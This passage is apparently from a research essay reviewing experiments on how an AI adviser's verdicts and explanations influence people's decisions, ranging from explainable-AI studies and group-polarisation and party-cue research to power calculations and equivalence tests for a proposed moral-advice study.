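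Seeing the answer doesn't always stop people from learning, though. On some questions, participants chose a meal without the AI, then heard whether they were right and read the same explanation the Meal Assistant would have given. They learned about as much as the explanation-only group, scoring between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three experiments. In the second experiment, the Meal Assistant gave people nearly the same information in the same order, but they learned nothing measurable. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have paid more attention to an explanation when it was feedback on their own answer than when it was optional advice from an AI. So people may ignore reasons because of how they see the source, as well as because the reasons come with a verdict.

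The experiments also have limits as a model for the laptop study. None had a verdict-only group, and explanations with and without a recommendation were tested in separate experiments with different participants. The display also drew attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, but to the recommended answer when there was one. People took the final test within minutes, so we don't know how long they remembered the information about the avocados.

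The Meal Assistant was also always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be, so the experiments can't show whether people who read only an explanation would notice a bad one. The explanations largely gave away the verdict. If one meal contains an avocado and the question is about fat, "avocados are a significant source of fat" is nearly enough to identify the answer.

This leakage differs from the kind in the laptop study, where Colin can see that all three points favour the sale and guess the AI's verdict without weighing any of them. With the meals, he would have to connect the fact about avocados to the food in front of him, which is most of what there is to learn. He would still be taking the AI's word about avocados, so the people who learned had deferred to the AI about a fact and then reasoned from it themselves.

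Explanations alone also helped some people more than others. The learning score was 0.39 among people who enjoy thinking hard and 0.26 among those who enjoy it less, while the two groups learned about equally from feedback. The effect of a reasons-only text may similarly depend on whether people are willing to work through the reasons, as Petty and Cacioppo would expect.

### Evidence for and against each option

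*Evaluative AI*, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, also leaves out the recommendation. Such a system might show a doctor that diseases A and C are the most likely diagnoses and give the evidence for and against each. The doctor chooses what to look into and makes the decision. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that recommends one option and then explains it can make people fixate on its answer or dismiss it without much thought.

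For moral advice, this would be the two-sided list, with considerations for both the uncle and the online buyer. It has the same problem with weights. Yin and colleagues want the system to rank the options by the strength of the evidence. In their medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. They treat the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a person who wants to defer could pick the top option.

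Early tests of evaluative AI had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision*, people judged house prices better with evidence for all three price levels than with a recommendation or with evidence for the AI's choice alone, and they took no longer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, by Kornowicz, reports no significant improvement when participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

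Kornowicz ran all four conditions that the laptop study needs: no AI, evidence only, recommendation only, and both. A fifth group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. People looked at the evidence only superficially. It may also have been hard to use, since it consisted of the contributions that an algorithm, SHAP, assigned to each person's characteristics. SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide a prediction among the facts that went into it, so comparing the evidence on each side would roughly reveal the AI's estimate, as with the house prices.

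A larger study found a clear benefit when the AI was wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 people in Germany an imitation social media feed with two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose which legal provision each one broke, such as the law against incitement or the law against hate speech. A third worked without AI, a third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. For each person who had AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

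| Share choosing the correct provision | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

People did 4.7 points worse with arguments for and against than with a recommendation of one provision when the AI was right, and 28 points better when it was wrong. If these figures are accurate, recommending one provision gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. That threshold is rough, because the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant and could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 13 points. Decisions also took longer with the arguments, at a median of almost four minutes compared with about three and a half.

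When the AI was wrong, the two-sided version still gave stronger supporting arguments for the wrong provision than for its rivals, but most people chose correctly. This suggests that people don't automatically adopt whichever side a list seems to favour, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use two-sided lists in a moral study.

The arguments for and against helped most when the AI suggested a wrong provision that closely resembled the right one, which was the kind of mistake people were most likely to accept. They helped much less when the AI suggested an irrelevant provision, which people tended to reject anyway. The sentient laptops in Landes and colleagues' third experiment were more like the irrelevant provisions than the similar ones.

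However, Sekwenz and colleagues made two changes at once. Compared with the group that saw a recommendation, the other AI group saw no highlighted verdict and also saw arguments for other provisions. Either change could explain the 28 points. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a reasons-only condition, in which another group saw the rationale for the AI's choice without the highlighting.

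Participants also had to explain in writing why each post was illegal. Those who saw arguments on both sides chose better provisions when the AI was wrong, but their explanations were no better than anyone else's. Hills treats giving an explanation in your own words as part of understanding why something is right or wrong, so people may reach better answers without understanding more. But everyone had to pick out the legal elements and quote evidence on the reporting form, which may have raised all the explanations to a similar standard.

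### Verdicts with and without explanations

More experiments compare a bare verdict with an explained one. Like the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues, they measure F − V, but on questions with correct answers.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75 per cent of them. The researchers varied whether the AI explained its verdict and whether participants also saw two additional verdicts, one that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone.

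| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Explaining the overall verdict made people about 4 points more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. These explanations look like the merely persuasive reasons in the invented example. Accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than the participants. Someone who copied every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, higher than all four groups.

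Across all the groups, explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, but not how often they followed wrong advice. The result for wrong advice is less certain because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which left much less evidence about it. The researchers found no significant difference between the two effects, and therefore no good evidence that explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

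The separate verdicts had their effect only when they agreed. Showing them then raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71 to 80 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5 to 75 per cent. Yet the AI was no more likely to be right when its two verdicts agreed. Both came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, a bit like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru. People might make the same mistake with a one-sided list of moral reasons. Joan may find three considerations for the sale more impressive than one, although the same AI wrote all three to support the same verdict.

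Another experiment used a more subjective task. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports on 228 people who screened 48 proposals submitted to an innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some saw whether an AI would pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the AI's verdict and its rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts.

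Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to make the choice the AI recommended. Adding explanations increased compliance further but led to no better decisions than bare recommendations did. Rationales increased agreement most when people found them persuasive and they were consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues think people used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the AI was right, which is what Joan does.

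The researchers have since changed their account of how much the AI helped. In the 2025 version, people made better decisions with either kind of AI advice than they did alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. Explanations made people especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. In both versions, people followed the AI more often when it explained its recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations.

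The size of the extra compliance is less clear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the study, reports that people working alone agreed with the AI 54 per cent of the time, while people given either kind of advice agreed roughly 75 per cent of the time. If those figures are correct, nearly all of the overall increase came from the verdict, and the explanations may have mattered mainly for particular decisions, such as rejections.

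Explanations don't always increase compliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Without an explanation, people used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they used 76 and 39 per cent. Neither this explanation nor one that described the AI's uncertainty made a significant difference.

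These participants were much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than the people judging cars, with a gap of about 37 points instead of 12. The claims may have been easier, and the participants also saw how certain the AI was. But the documents probably helped, and people said they relied on them more than on anything else. Explanations made participants check less, which is a problem when the explanation is wrong. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups with explanations.

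One result suggests that an AI's explanations can do more harm than good. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The probability is itself useful information, so this doesn't compare an explanation with a bare verdict. In August 2026, the researchers revised the paper to report that the differences between their four kinds of AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). They also removed the word "persuasion" from the title.

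### What carries over to moral questions

The car experiment is mainly a warning about how to interpret F − V. Adding explanations raised agreement with the AI about used cars by about 4 points but didn't help people notice when it was wrong. If adding reasons to a moral verdict raised agreement by the same amount, that wouldn't show that the reasons had convinced 4 people in 100 on their merits. The increase could come from people like Joan, and the researcher would have no wrong verdicts with which to identify them.

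Explanations may even have more of this effect on moral questions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the innovation proposals, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues separated objective criteria from subjective ones. Explanations made no significant difference to compliance on the objective criteria, but raised it by 12 points on the subjective ones. Whether to break a promise to your uncle is closer to a subjective criterion, so explanations might raise compliance similarly there.

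Neither Krügel and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues found such an increase for moral advice, perhaps because people know more about promises than about other people's inventions. Someone screening an unfamiliar proposal may have little to go on except the AI's rationale, whereas people can think of the arguments about the footbridge dilemma for themselves.

The proposals fall between factual and moral questions because their answer key was itself a set of human judgments. A researcher studying moral advice could do something similar with dilemmas on which nearly everybody agrees, which Singer and colleagues excluded because they wanted disagreement. The AI could recommend the option that almost everyone rejects, with and without reasons. If people were more likely to follow the recommendation when it came with reasons, that would be some evidence that the reasons were worsening their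 judgment instead of improving it. It would not be proof, because nearly everybody has been wrong about moral questions before, and an argument that changes their minds may be a good one.

A safer option is to test the factual parts of moral advice, which have correct answers. Suppose the uncle in the question offered $200, but the AI's reasons include the false claim that he offered only $100 and was taking advantage of the seller. Participants can check this claim against the question. If it persuades as many people as a true one would, participants are not examining the reasons very closely. This would measure how carefully people read the advice, but not how well they weigh a promise against $100.

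The nutrition experiments apply less directly to moral questions. People who don't know that avocados are fatty can learn it from one sentence, but few adults need an AI to tell them that breaking a promise might upset someone. Moral reasons more often remind people of something they already know, or point out that it applies. A reasons-only text might therefore change fewer answers than an explanation about food. But when it does change someone's answer, that person is less likely to have taken the AI's word for the reason. Ruth can ask herself whether her uncle would mind, whereas the people choosing meals had no way to check whether avocados are fatty.

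People can also have a personal reason to prefer one answer to a moral question. Someone choosing between meals for a quiz score has no such reason, but the laptop's owner would like the extra $100. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendations. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial, which suggests that they didn't want to find out about the discrimination.

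An experiment that shows everyone the reasons would miss this. With a real chatbot, a seller who wants the money can ask for a one-word answer and never read about the uncle. To find out how often people do this, a researcher could add a group that sees the verdict first and has to click to see the reasons. This group would show how many people want the reasons, but it couldn't replace the full-advice condition, because people who click will differ from those who don't.

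## Earlier experiments on other people's arguments and positions

Psychologists tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of conclusions long before chatbots existed. They had noticed that people who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after a discussion, which they called *group polarisation*. In a discussion, people hear each other's reasons and learn each other's positions at the same time, so either could cause the shift.

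### Why discussion makes groups more extreme

Many of the early experiments used the Choice Dilemma Questionnaire. In one of its stories, an engineer with a safe but modestly paid job could join a new company that might make him much better off or might fail. Participants state the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to move. Group members who are fairly willing to see him take the risk usually become more willing after discussing it.

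One account is that the arguments change people's minds. In a group that favours the new company, most of the arguments people hear are for it, and some are new to them. The rival account, *social comparison*, is that people change because they learn the others' positions. Someone who thought of herself as bold finds that everyone else is just as bold, so she takes a bolder position to stay ahead. The others' positions change her answer without giving her any reasons, as the AI's verdict changes Colin's, but she isn't deferring, because she doesn't have to think the others are right.

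In 1973 the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur arranged group discussions in which members might be arguing for or against their own choice, so listeners couldn't tell which choice a speaker favored. Groups still shifted when members argued for their own choices, but not when they argued against them, presumably because people find better arguments for what they believe. Arguments could therefore move a group that had no reliable information about anyone's position, which is close to what a reasons-only condition tests.

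But people sometimes shift after learning others' choices without hearing any arguments. Burnstein and Vinokur suspected that these people were working out why the others had chosen as they did. In their 1975 experiment, some participants learned the others' choices and then wrote down arguments about the same dilemma. Others learned the choices but had to write about a different dilemma, and a third group wrote about the original dilemma without learning the choices. Only the first group, who knew the choices and had a chance to think about them, shifted.

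People in a verdict-only condition may do the same, and a version of the 1975 design could measure it. After reading the verdict, half of the group could write about the laptop for three minutes while the other half write about the car with the failing radiator. If the verdict changes the views of only those who write about the laptop, much of V − Q comes from people's own reasoning, whereas Colin would agree with the verdict whichever topic he wrote about.

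People may also treat a bare choice as a sign that there are good reasons for it. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments with 122 female undergraduates and proposes that people admire extreme choices because such choices suggest the chooser has persuasive reasons. Colin may likewise assume that the AI has a good argument for its verdict. He would still be deferring, since he hasn't seen or assessed that argument.

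*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* describes a 1977 proposal by Sanders and Baron that people are motivated to shift by comparing themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. The paper's position is that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. The proposal still matters for the laptop study, because a seller who wants the extra $100 but feels guilty may only need an excuse. The AI's reasons would provide one, and she would change her answer in the reasons-only condition just as Ruth does, but without having weighed them very carefully.

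Evenly divided groups offered another test. As *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* explains, social comparison implies that two opposing factions of similar size should move further apart, since each member compares herself with her own side. If arguments change people's attitudes, the factions should move closer together, because each hears points it hadn't considered. The factions did move closer together, which counts against that version of social comparison, though the same would happen if people simply moved toward the group's average position.

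Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of published experiments found that both processes contribute to polarisation and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. That ranking doesn't transfer directly to AI advice, because an experimenter can make either process look stronger by choosing better arguments or more surprising positions. The positions in these experiments also belonged to fellow students, who had no special claim to be right about engineers' careers.

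People also repeat their own attitudes during discussion, which may cause part of the polarisation. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found support for this in two studies, reported in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. A participant in a stepwise study answers the laptop question three times, so she might become more extreme whatever the AI tells her. This is another reason to include a group that answers three times with nothing new to read.

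### Arguments that people can check

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris three similar problems. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting. After answering each problem, the students read another participant's answer and justification on a printed sheet, with no signs of how confident that person had been.

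Students switched answers in 18 of 40 cases when they had answered wrongly and then read an argument for the right answer, but in none of 35 cases when they had answered correctly and then read an argument for the wrong one. If they had only been copying other people, they should have switched to the wrong answer in at least a few of those 35 cases.

The students always saw the other person's answer together with an argument, so this test had neither a reasons-only nor a verdict-only condition. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, came closer to having a verdict-only condition. In its first experiment, the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

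Trouche and colleagues also used a harder puzzle, in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't, and participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument like this, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer properly. People who had been more confident in their first answer were no less likely to switch.

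One of the follow-up experiments deserves copying. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which is impossible to determine, and showed people the same two arguments, one for each answer. The argument for "yes" read just as smoothly but was no longer valid. Only one of 26 people who had correctly answered "cannot be determined" changed her mind, compared with 21 of 50 who had wrongly given that answer to the original puzzle. If the wording alone had been persuasive, it should have swayed both groups.

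A researcher could do this with the laptop by showing all participants the same four sentences from the AI, including the one about the uncle probably understanding, but telling half of them in the question itself that the uncle has already said he would be upset. People who weigh the reasons should be much less inclined to sell in that version. Joan, who is impressed by how well the AI argues, would be equally impressed in both. This seems a better test of her than sentient laptops, because the text that impresses her stays the same.

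Trouche and colleagues then had students in Switzerland attempt the original puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students they analysed, the share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 groups with a member who had solved it beforehand adopted the right answer, although in four of them another member had been more confident. Even here, fewer students understood the answer than agreed with it. Each student then tackled two new puzzles alone. The answer to one was "cannot be determined", to catch anyone who had merely learned to say yes. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. Some of the other 24 had probably just gone along with the group.

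Good arguments didn't always persuade the group. In an experiment with French ten-year-olds, the right answer prevailed on two arithmetic problems in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody already had it. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's trades, it prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups, and confident children with the wrong answer often got their way. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right had good explanations but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

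Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to outweigh confidence. They note that people making numerical estimates give more weight to more confident opinions. Moral questions seem closer to numerical estimates in this respect, because nobody can show that a promise outweighs $100 in the way that anyone can check that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10. The AI's reasons will therefore probably have less of an advantage over its verdict on moral questions.

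### Party endorsements and policy content

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen used a subject on which people do disagree about values. He invented two welfare policies. The generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, full medical insurance and job training. The stringent one paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and no food stamps or job training. Liberal students read about one policy, either with no mention of parties or in an article reporting that the "wrong" party supported it. They then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 7.

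| | No party mentioned | Party position given |
|---|---|---|
| Generous policy | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) |
| Stringent policy | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) |

When the students didn't know where the parties stood, they preferred the generous policy. Once they knew, they supported a harsh policy from their own party more than a generous one from the other party. Conservative students showed the reverse pattern in another study.

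But the article that gave the parties' positions also quoted politicians arguing for and against the policy, so it was closer to full advice than to a bare verdict. Cohen therefore gave the generous policy to 29 more liberals and told some of them what percentage of each party supported it, without the politicians' arguments. Average support was 5.20 without the percentages and 4.07 when they showed that Democrats opposed the policy, so a bare position was enough to move people by more than a point.

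Cohen's last study suggests that students who followed their party had not stopped thinking about the policy. Liberals read about a job-training programme for people on welfare, and some also learned that Democrats opposed it. Those who knew about the opposition supported the programme less (3.67 against 4.97), but they listed just as many thoughts about it and remembered just as many details. They were more likely to assume that the programme offered menial work and less likely to assume that it offered good wages. In Cohen's analysis, these more negative thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect, though some of them may have been justifications for a view the students had already taken from their party.

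The same thing could happen with the laptop. "Your uncle may well understand" is vague, and a reader who has just seen a recommendation to sell may imagine a more relaxed uncle than someone who has read only the reasons. F − R would then include people who read the reasons differently because of the verdict, as well as people who took the AI's word. The researcher can check by asking both groups how upset they think the uncle would be. If the full-advice group expects him to mind less, the verdict has changed how people picture the facts.

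Ratings of the arguments wouldn't reveal this. Cohen gave some of the students scientific evidence for the job-training programme. They rated these arguments as equally strong whether or not they knew that Democrats opposed the programme, but knowing this still lowered their support for it. Students also didn't think their party had influenced them much. In Cohen's first study, they rated the influence of what typical Democrats or Republicans believe at 3.25 out of 7, and that of the policy's details at 5.71.

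### Crossing leaders' positions with arguments

Twenty years later, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, reported an experiment on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Each gave their opinions on 5 of 24 issues, as two of the researchers explain in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. On waterboarding, for example, a Trump voter might learn that Trump supported it, or read that it rarely produces reliable intelligence, or see both.

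Invented figures show how this design measures both effects at once. They are average ratings of support, on a seven-point scale, for a policy that the leader favours.

| | No argument | Argument against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's position not shown | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Leader's position shown | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Across each row, the argument lowers support by 0.3 points, whether or not people know the leader's position. Down each column, the leader's position raises support by 0.5 points, with or without the argument. Every participant counts towards both estimates. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the researcher compares the 200 who saw the argument with the 200 who didn't, then regroups the same 400 to measure the leader's effect. If party loyalty had made people ignore the argument, the bottom right figure would be 4.5 instead of 4.2.

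The real results followed this pattern. The leaders' positions moved people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on those who didn't. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the experiment and found the results robust.

This result doesn't justify expecting the effects of an AI's verdict and reasons to add as neatly. In the laptop study, the verdict and the reasons support the same conclusion, so their effects can overlap, as they do for Miriam, who needs only one of them. That overlap can't occur when a leader and an argument support opposite sides. This experiment also couldn't capture Joan's response, since she trusts an adviser because of how well it argues, and the leaders weren't the ones arguing. The interaction could therefore be zero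 here and well away from zero in the laptop study.

The experiment tests whether knowing a verdict makes people less open to arguments for the other side. In an AI version, the chatbot would recommend the sale, and some participants would then read a case for keeping the promise, written by someone else. If that case were as persuasive to people who had seen the recommendation as to people who hadn't, deference to AI would be less worrying, because a good counterargument could still change their minds.

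These findings seem to conflict with Cohen's, since his students gave little weight to the policies' content. But Cohen's students had to judge for themselves what an unfamiliar policy would do, while Tappin and colleagues' participants read explicit arguments about issues such as the death penalty. Cohen expected party positions to matter most when people could interpret a policy in several ways. His samples were also small, and he picked students with strong political views.

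Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cues*, ran two large experiments on ways to weaken the influence of party cues. Giving people information about the policy weakened it, but getting them to think harder did not. Telling participants in the laptop study to consider the question carefully may therefore do little to stop them deferring. The effect of information is ambiguous, because the researchers note, according to the research funder NOMIS Foundation, that some people may use policy details only to work out which position suits their social group. This is much like Colin reading three points in favour of the sale and guessing what the AI recommended.

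### From people to chatbots

These findings make it likely that an AI's reasons and its verdict would each change some people's answers to a moral question. Some of the people who changed their answers after seeing only the verdict would probably have thought of reasons themselves. The size of these effects is harder to predict, because a chatbot differs from a party leader or a fellow student in ways that could make them larger or smaller.

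According to Cohen, people adopt their party's position because they assume that its members share their values. They have less reason to assume this about ChatGPT, which doesn't belong to a party. Its verdicts might therefore be less persuasive than a party leader's, but the difference is probably smaller than people's lower trust in ChatGPT would suggest. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people read about a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the messenger came from their own party instead of the other one, their trust in the messenger rose by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their support for the proposal rose by only about 0.4 points in each party. Landes and colleagues' participants likewise rated the philosopher Frederick Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but didn't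 follow him any more than they followed ChatGPT.

Some people will also dislike taking moral advice from a machine, and a verdict can move them away from its conclusion. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that endorsements from partisan figures often made Americans less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19, while expert guidance and nonpartisan information often made them more willing. Because V − Q shows only the net change, it could hide such reactions to an AI's verdict.

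Reputation also matters, because people know roughly what to expect from a party. In Cohen's first study, a policy gained support when its backers seemed to act out of character, so a generous policy did better than a stringent one if Republicans backed it. People may similarly expect a chatbot to recommend keeping promises, and take more notice when it recommends choosing the money. This may partly explain why egoistic advice moved Landes and colleagues' participants further than altruistic advice. The researcher can measure these expectations by using the pilot group that guesses the AI's recommendation after reading only the question.

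Finally, politicians have something to gain from people's agreement. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) found in three survey experiments that people followed their party's endorsement significantly less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors were behind it. A chatbot has no obvious interest in who gets the laptop, so people may be less guarded with it than with a party. To test this, the researcher could ask a random half of participants to imagine that the chatbot's maker earns a fee whenever someone sells through the online marketplace. Like the retraction, this should weaken Colin's agreement more than Ruth's.

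## Analysing the results: sample size, uncertainty and claims of no difference

Suppose a researcher runs the laptop study with 100 people in each condition, and 68 agree with the AI after the full advice and 65 after the verdict alone. The difference isn't statistically significant, because chance would produce one at least that large more than one time in 20 even if the reasons had no effect. This doesn't show that the reasons made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −10 to +16 points, so the results are compatible with the reasons having persuaded 16 people in 100.

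In both of the main experiments on AI moral advice, the researchers go from finding no evidence of a difference to claiming that there is none. Krügel and colleagues report that the influence of reasoned and unreasoned advice "does not statistically differ", then conclude that reasoned advice has no more influence. Landes and colleagues write that they found no evidence of a difference, but elsewhere say that the advice with good reasons was "just as persuasive" as the advice without. This problem is also common in economics. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals. Between 36 and 63 per cent of the estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was practically zero.

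### Equivalence tests

No statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a researcher can show that it is too small to matter. She must first choose a *margin*, the smallest difference she would care about. For lower back pain, the paper gives a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is roughly where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. The laptop study has no such threshold, so she might choose 5 percentage points, reasoning that nobody would redesign a chatbot to change fewer than 5 answers in 100.

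Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. Here, the first would test whether the data rule out the possibility that reasons lower agreement by 5 points or more, and the second whether they rule out an increase of that size. If the data rule out both, the researcher can claim that any difference is smaller than 5 points. With the usual 5 per cent error rate, this is equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

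Lakens recommends setting the equivalence margin before collecting the data. According to *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), a margin that is too small makes the test hard to pass, and one that is too large makes passing it meaningless. A researcher who has already seen the confidence interval could choose a margin just large enough for the test to pass.

### What the footbridge experiment rules out

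Krügel and colleagues measured the gap between the answers of people given opposite advice about the footbridge dilemma. To estimate how much an argument changed the advice's effect, we need the difference between the gap with an argument and the gap without one, along with its confidence interval. They don't report this interval, but we can estimate it from their percentages and group totals.

The totals imply that the four groups who knew the advice came from ChatGPT had between about 147 and 178 members each. The variance of each group's approval rate is the share who approved of pushing times the share who didn't, divided by the number of people in the group. For the group that read an argument for the sacrifice, this is 0.70 × 0.30 / 178, or about 0.0012. The four variances add up to 0.0047, and the square root of that sum is the standard error, 0.069 or 6.9 percentage points. The 95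 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 13.5 points, on each side of the estimate.

| Source named | Gap with an argument | Gap without | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 points | 54 points | −11 points | −24 to +2 |
| Moral advisor | 57 points | 59 points | −2 points | −15 to +11 |

When participants knew that ChatGPT was the source, the interval rules out arguments widening the gap by more than about 2 points. This is good evidence that arguments added very little to ChatGPT's verdict, but it doesn't show that they made no difference, because they may have narrowed the gap by as much as 24 points, almost half the effect of the bare advice. For the moral advisor, arguments could have widened the gap by up to 11 points or narrowed it by up to 15.

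These are differences between gaps, and a change in the gap is twice the change in average agreement. Halving them gives F − V in the laptop study's terms, which is between about −12 and +1 points for ChatGPT and between about −7 and +5 for the moral advisor.

Averaging the two sources gives a more precise estimate of the difference in gaps, −6.5 points with a 90 per cent interval from about −14 to +1. The equivalence test fails with a margin of 10 points but passes with a margin of 15, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing these figures could reach either conclusion.

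### Good reasons and the laptop

In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, good reasons moved answers about 3 points further than a bare recommendation did. The 95 per cent interval, recalculated from their published averages and test results, is roughly −1 to +7 points. The bare recommendation moved people by 7 points, so good reasons could have doubled that shift or slightly reduced it. With a margin of 7 points, reasons could double the effect of the advice and still count as making no difference, so that margin would be far too wide.

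Landes and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Answers after the advice had a standard deviation of about 35 points, so that difference is nearly 9 points, which is more than the effect of the bare recommendation. The experiment was more sensitive than planned, because adjusting for each person's earlier answer removed much of the variation between people, but it could still reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. If good reasons had moved people 50 per cent further than the bare recommendation did, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

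### How many participants

When the outcome is agreeing or not, the variance in a group is the share who agree multiplied by the share who don't. It is 0.25 when half agree and about 0.2 when 72 per cent do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group is

number of groups compared × variance × 7.85 / difference².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. With a variance of 0.2, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires 2 × 0.2 × 7.85 / 0.1², or about 310 people per group and 630 in all. Detecting a 10-point difference of differences, such as the interaction, involves four groups and requires about 630 people per group, or some 2,500 in all.

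That fourfold increase is easy to overlook. Krügel and colleagues divided their 1,269 participants among eight groups. For each source, they had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between gaps only if it was about 19 points or more.

The invented shares from the laptop study (40, 55, 65 and 68 per cent) show how much the requirement depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Size | People needed per group |
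|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone, V − Q | 25 points | 60 |
| Reasons alone, R − Q | 15 points | 170 |
| Verdict added to reasons, F − R | 13 points | 220 |
| Interaction | −12 points | 510 |
| Reasons added to verdict, F − V | 3 points | 3,900 |

A study with 630 people per group would very probably detect the 13-point verdict dependence and miss the 3-point effect of adding reasons to the verdict. If its author reported only which results were significant, readers would conclude that reasons don't matter once people know the verdict. That conclusion might be accurate enough for a chatbot designer, but the study wouldn't have established it.

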